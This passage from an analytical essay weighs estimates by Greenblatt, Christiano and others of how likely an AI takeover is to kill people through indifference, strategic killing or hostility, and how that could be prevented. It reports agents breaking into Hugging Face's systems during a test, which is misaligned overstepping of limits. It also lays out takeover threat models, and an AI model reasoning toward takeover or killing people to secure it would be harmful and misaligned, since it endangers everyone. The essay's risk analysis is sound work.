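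His figure for expansion starts from an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because it cared or because someone else might reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, then lowers this to 15% because the motive might turn out to be strong. That leaves an 85% chance that the motive would be enough, and multiplying the two 85% figures gives a 72% chance that people are safe from expansion. He reduces the remaining 28% to about 25% because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly.

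By these estimates, strict indifference accounts for only about half of the danger from expansion. Of the 28%, 15 percentage points come from AI with no motive to spare people, and the other 13 come from AI whose motive to spare them is too weak. Greenblatt's category also includes killing people who get slightly in the way of construction, which is closer to strategic killing. He therefore disagrees with Christiano less than he seems to. Christiano thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of death than conflict between AI systems.

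All these figures are Greenblatt's guesses. He calls the notes low-effort and says he ran out of time to discuss why an AI would want to keep people alive, although the result depends heavily on that. One reader who accepted the general reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about people at no more than 10% to 15%. If we replace Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, the chance that nothing holds expansion back rises from 28% to 87%. If the chance of extinction from expansion grows in proportion, it rises to about 47%. A participant in the earlier discussion of Soares's essay gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

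### When slight concern isn't enough

An impatient AI could lose much more by sparing people than a patient one would. If it valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a one-month delay to spare people would reduce what it got by about 0.08%, roughly 800,000 times Christiano's figure of one billionth. But Greenblatt notes that an impatient AI would also gain less from a takeover that took years, and would have more reason to accept a deal with people.

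AI systems could lose even more by protecting people if they are racing each other. Suppose two systems own equal amounts of industry that doubles every six months, which is within the range of the fastest estimates discussed earlier. If one pauses for a month to move people to safety, it then owns 47% of the total instead of 50%. If shares in the final settlement reflect this, it has lost about 6% of everything it could have had. That is nearly 60 million times a billionth, so an AI that cared slightly about people might not pause. Neither system would lose its share if both paused together, so the danger in this case comes from their failure to agree, even if both would rather let people live.

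An AI could also want people to survive but fail to save them, much as large organisations tend to neglect very small priorities. A mining company might gladly pay $5 to move a rare frog off its site, but the frog will die if nobody is assigned to look for it. Greenblatt considers such neglect possible but unlikely in a very capable AI.

Greenblatt thinks that an AI that cared slightly about people might keep them alive in shelters while its industry boiled the oceans, because building shelters would delay the AI less than preserving the Earth would. His estimate of extinction therefore leaves out some of the worst outcomes for living conditions, in which people survive a takeover but the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

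Christiano expects the delay to be less than a month in most cases and almost certainly less than a year. A month seems too short, because sheltering eight billion people in that time would mean housing about 3,100 every second. A patient AI without rivals would lose at most around ten billionths of its resources even if the delay lasted ten years, so Christiano's argument would still hold for it, but an AI in a race could not accept a delay that long.

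### Whether people would fight back

In a reply to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin doubts that an AI's industry could kill billions of people without them fighting back. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would attack the machines with every means they had. Either they would win before the AI became too strong, or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. On this view, indifference starts the conflict, but most people die because the AI kills them for strategic reasons. The robots in Critch and Tsimerman's story similarly kill protesters who try to regain control.

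Levin therefore expects a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He compares it to airline accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is weak, because passengers are all on the same plane, whereas people live on every continent. The Black Death killed roughly a third to a half of Europe's people, so a disaster can kill a huge number without killing nearly everyone. Levin's better argument is that armies, hospitals and power grids protect people, and once these fail, an AI could kill the survivors far more easily.

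Across all futures with superintelligence, he gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He says this means a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. That follows if takeovers happen only in the 37% of futures where AI kills at least 1% of people, and if about half of humanity dies in the middle group. If another 10% of all futures had takeovers that killed fewer than 1% of people, the average would fall to about 70%. The 89% figure therefore seems to depend on almost every takeover killing many people, which is the main point in dispute.

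An AI could take over with relatively little killing if people had already lost the means to resist. Levin thinks people would have to lose power almost instantly for this to happen, but Kulveit and colleagues describe how they could lose it slowly, as governments hand over their offices and armed forces to machines. Greenblatt adds that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies while it still needed them. Protests would pose little threat to an AI that already controlled the weapons, so it would have little reason to kill the protesters.

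Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh the downsides of its actions as carefully as Greenblatt and Christiano assume. He thinks that when today's systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or malicious persona, and that a future AI in such a state might kill people even if this greatly harmed its own interests. That would make hostility more likely than Greenblatt's 4% estimate. But one of the most serious incidents so far doesn't fit this pattern, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test worked.

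Greenblatt's 4% figure covers more than hostility. It includes an AI that rewires people's brains to make them approve of it, which he counts as a kind of death, though such an AI wants to change people rather than harm them. He thinks an AI could develop strong desires about people because they feature so heavily in its training, but that after reflection it would probably want something less specific.

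### What happened to other species

People have overwhelming power over other species, so their treatment of those species is a rough guide to how the powerful treat the weak. Clearing a forest for crops resembles indifference, and shooting wolves to protect sheep resembles strategic killing. Hunting and fishing don't closely match either, because people want the animal's body. They best match Yudkowsky's remark that an AI could use people's atoms for something else.

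Habitat loss usually does the most damage to biodiversity on land. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues, 2022) combined many earlier comparisons and ranked changes in land and sea use first, direct exploitation such as hunting, fishing and logging second, and pollution third. According to figures cited in *LIFE*, a study of how changes in land use affect extinctions, farming threatens 70% of land vertebrate species and logging threatens 46%, with many species facing both threats.

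The ranking of threats to wildlife can change with what researchers count. *How many species in the United States warrant consideration for Endangered Species Act protection?* lists 2,204 species and finds that habitat destruction threatens 92% of them, while overuse threatens 7%. But 60% of those species are plants, which are not hunted. *Halting predicted vertebrate declines requires tackling multiple drivers of biodiversity loss* examines 3,129 vertebrate populations and finds that exploitation affects 30.6% of them and habitat loss 27.2%. In the oceans, Jaureguiberry and colleagues found that exploitation and climate change do the most harm.

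The causes of past extinctions also seem to differ from present threats. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* links past losses on islands mainly to overexploitation and invasive species, such as rats that sailors brought by accident. Early hunters probably helped wipe out many large animals, although *Intergenerational justice, the impending sixth mass extinction, reproduction and advanced biotechnologies* notes that hunting and migration alone can't explain all those losses.

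This record supports the claim that a powerful species can destroy weaker ones without hating them. It doesn't show whether an AI would be more likely to kill people through indifference or strategy, because the studies measure habitat loss and hunting without separating out the animals that people killed as competitors. People also differ from wildlife in ways that could help or hurt them, since they can bargain with an AI but can also threaten it or build a rival.

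The record also raises a problem for Christiano, because many species have disappeared even though people care slightly about wild animals. One reason is that sparing them would have taken a lot of land. Crops alone cover about a tenth of the world's land, and farmers couldn't have given up much of that while losing only a billionth of their income. An AI with galaxies within reach could spare people by giving up a far smaller share of its resources. But while its industry was still confined to the Earth and it had rivals, its position would be more like the farmers'.

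Deliberate care can help species recover. *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* finds that species were more likely to have improved in status if people had reintroduced them or moved them to new sites. Conservationists may have chosen species with better prospects, so their efforts may not explain all of the improvement. But a vague preference for nature isn't enough for such projects, which need people whose job is to save a particular species.

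### How to prevent each kind of killing

A single AI takeover could involve strategy, indifference and hostility. The AI would have the strongest strategic reason to kill people who could stop it while it was still weak. Once it was secure, the greater danger would be its indifference to how its industry affected people. A hostile AI could kill people at any stage.

The amount an AI would give up by sparing people helps explain this order. Suppose that killing most people would raise its chance of a successful takeover from 98% to 99%. Sparing them would then mean giving up about 1% of everything it hoped to gain, which is ten million times the billionth it would give up by sparing them after the takeover. An AI willing to give up only a millionth of its resources would kill people during the takeover but spare any survivors afterwards. Greenblatt similarly thinks that slight concern for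 people could protect them from industrial expansion, but that only strong concern would greatly reduce deaths from the takeover itself.

If developers could give an AI a little lasting concern for people, they might prevent many of the deaths that indifference would cause. But a failed attempt could do harm by giving the AI strong but distorted goals for people. Such an AI might remake people to fit those goals, whereas an indifferent AI might have left some alive by chance.

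Reducing conflict would help against strategic killing and dangerous races. If people could make promises that an AI believed, it might have less reason to treat people as a threat. Greenblatt thinks some AI systems would accept deals. AI systems might also agree among themselves to slow down. But people would be unwise to promise never to resist, because the ability to shut an AI down may be what prevents a takeover.

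Preventing a takeover would protect people from all three motives. Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere. Greenblatt and Christiano don't treat their lower estimates of deaths as a reason to accept the risk. Christiano says a 10% chance of billions of deaths would be as unacceptable as a 90% chance, and Greenblatt points out that any survivors would have lost control of their future.

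### Whose indifference causes harm today

Today's resource harms come from the choices of people and institutions, so the turbines at Southaven are not evidence of how an AI would treat people if it took over. Regulators can require pollution controls without first working out how to make a company care about its neighbours, and those controls would be worth having even if an AI never took over.
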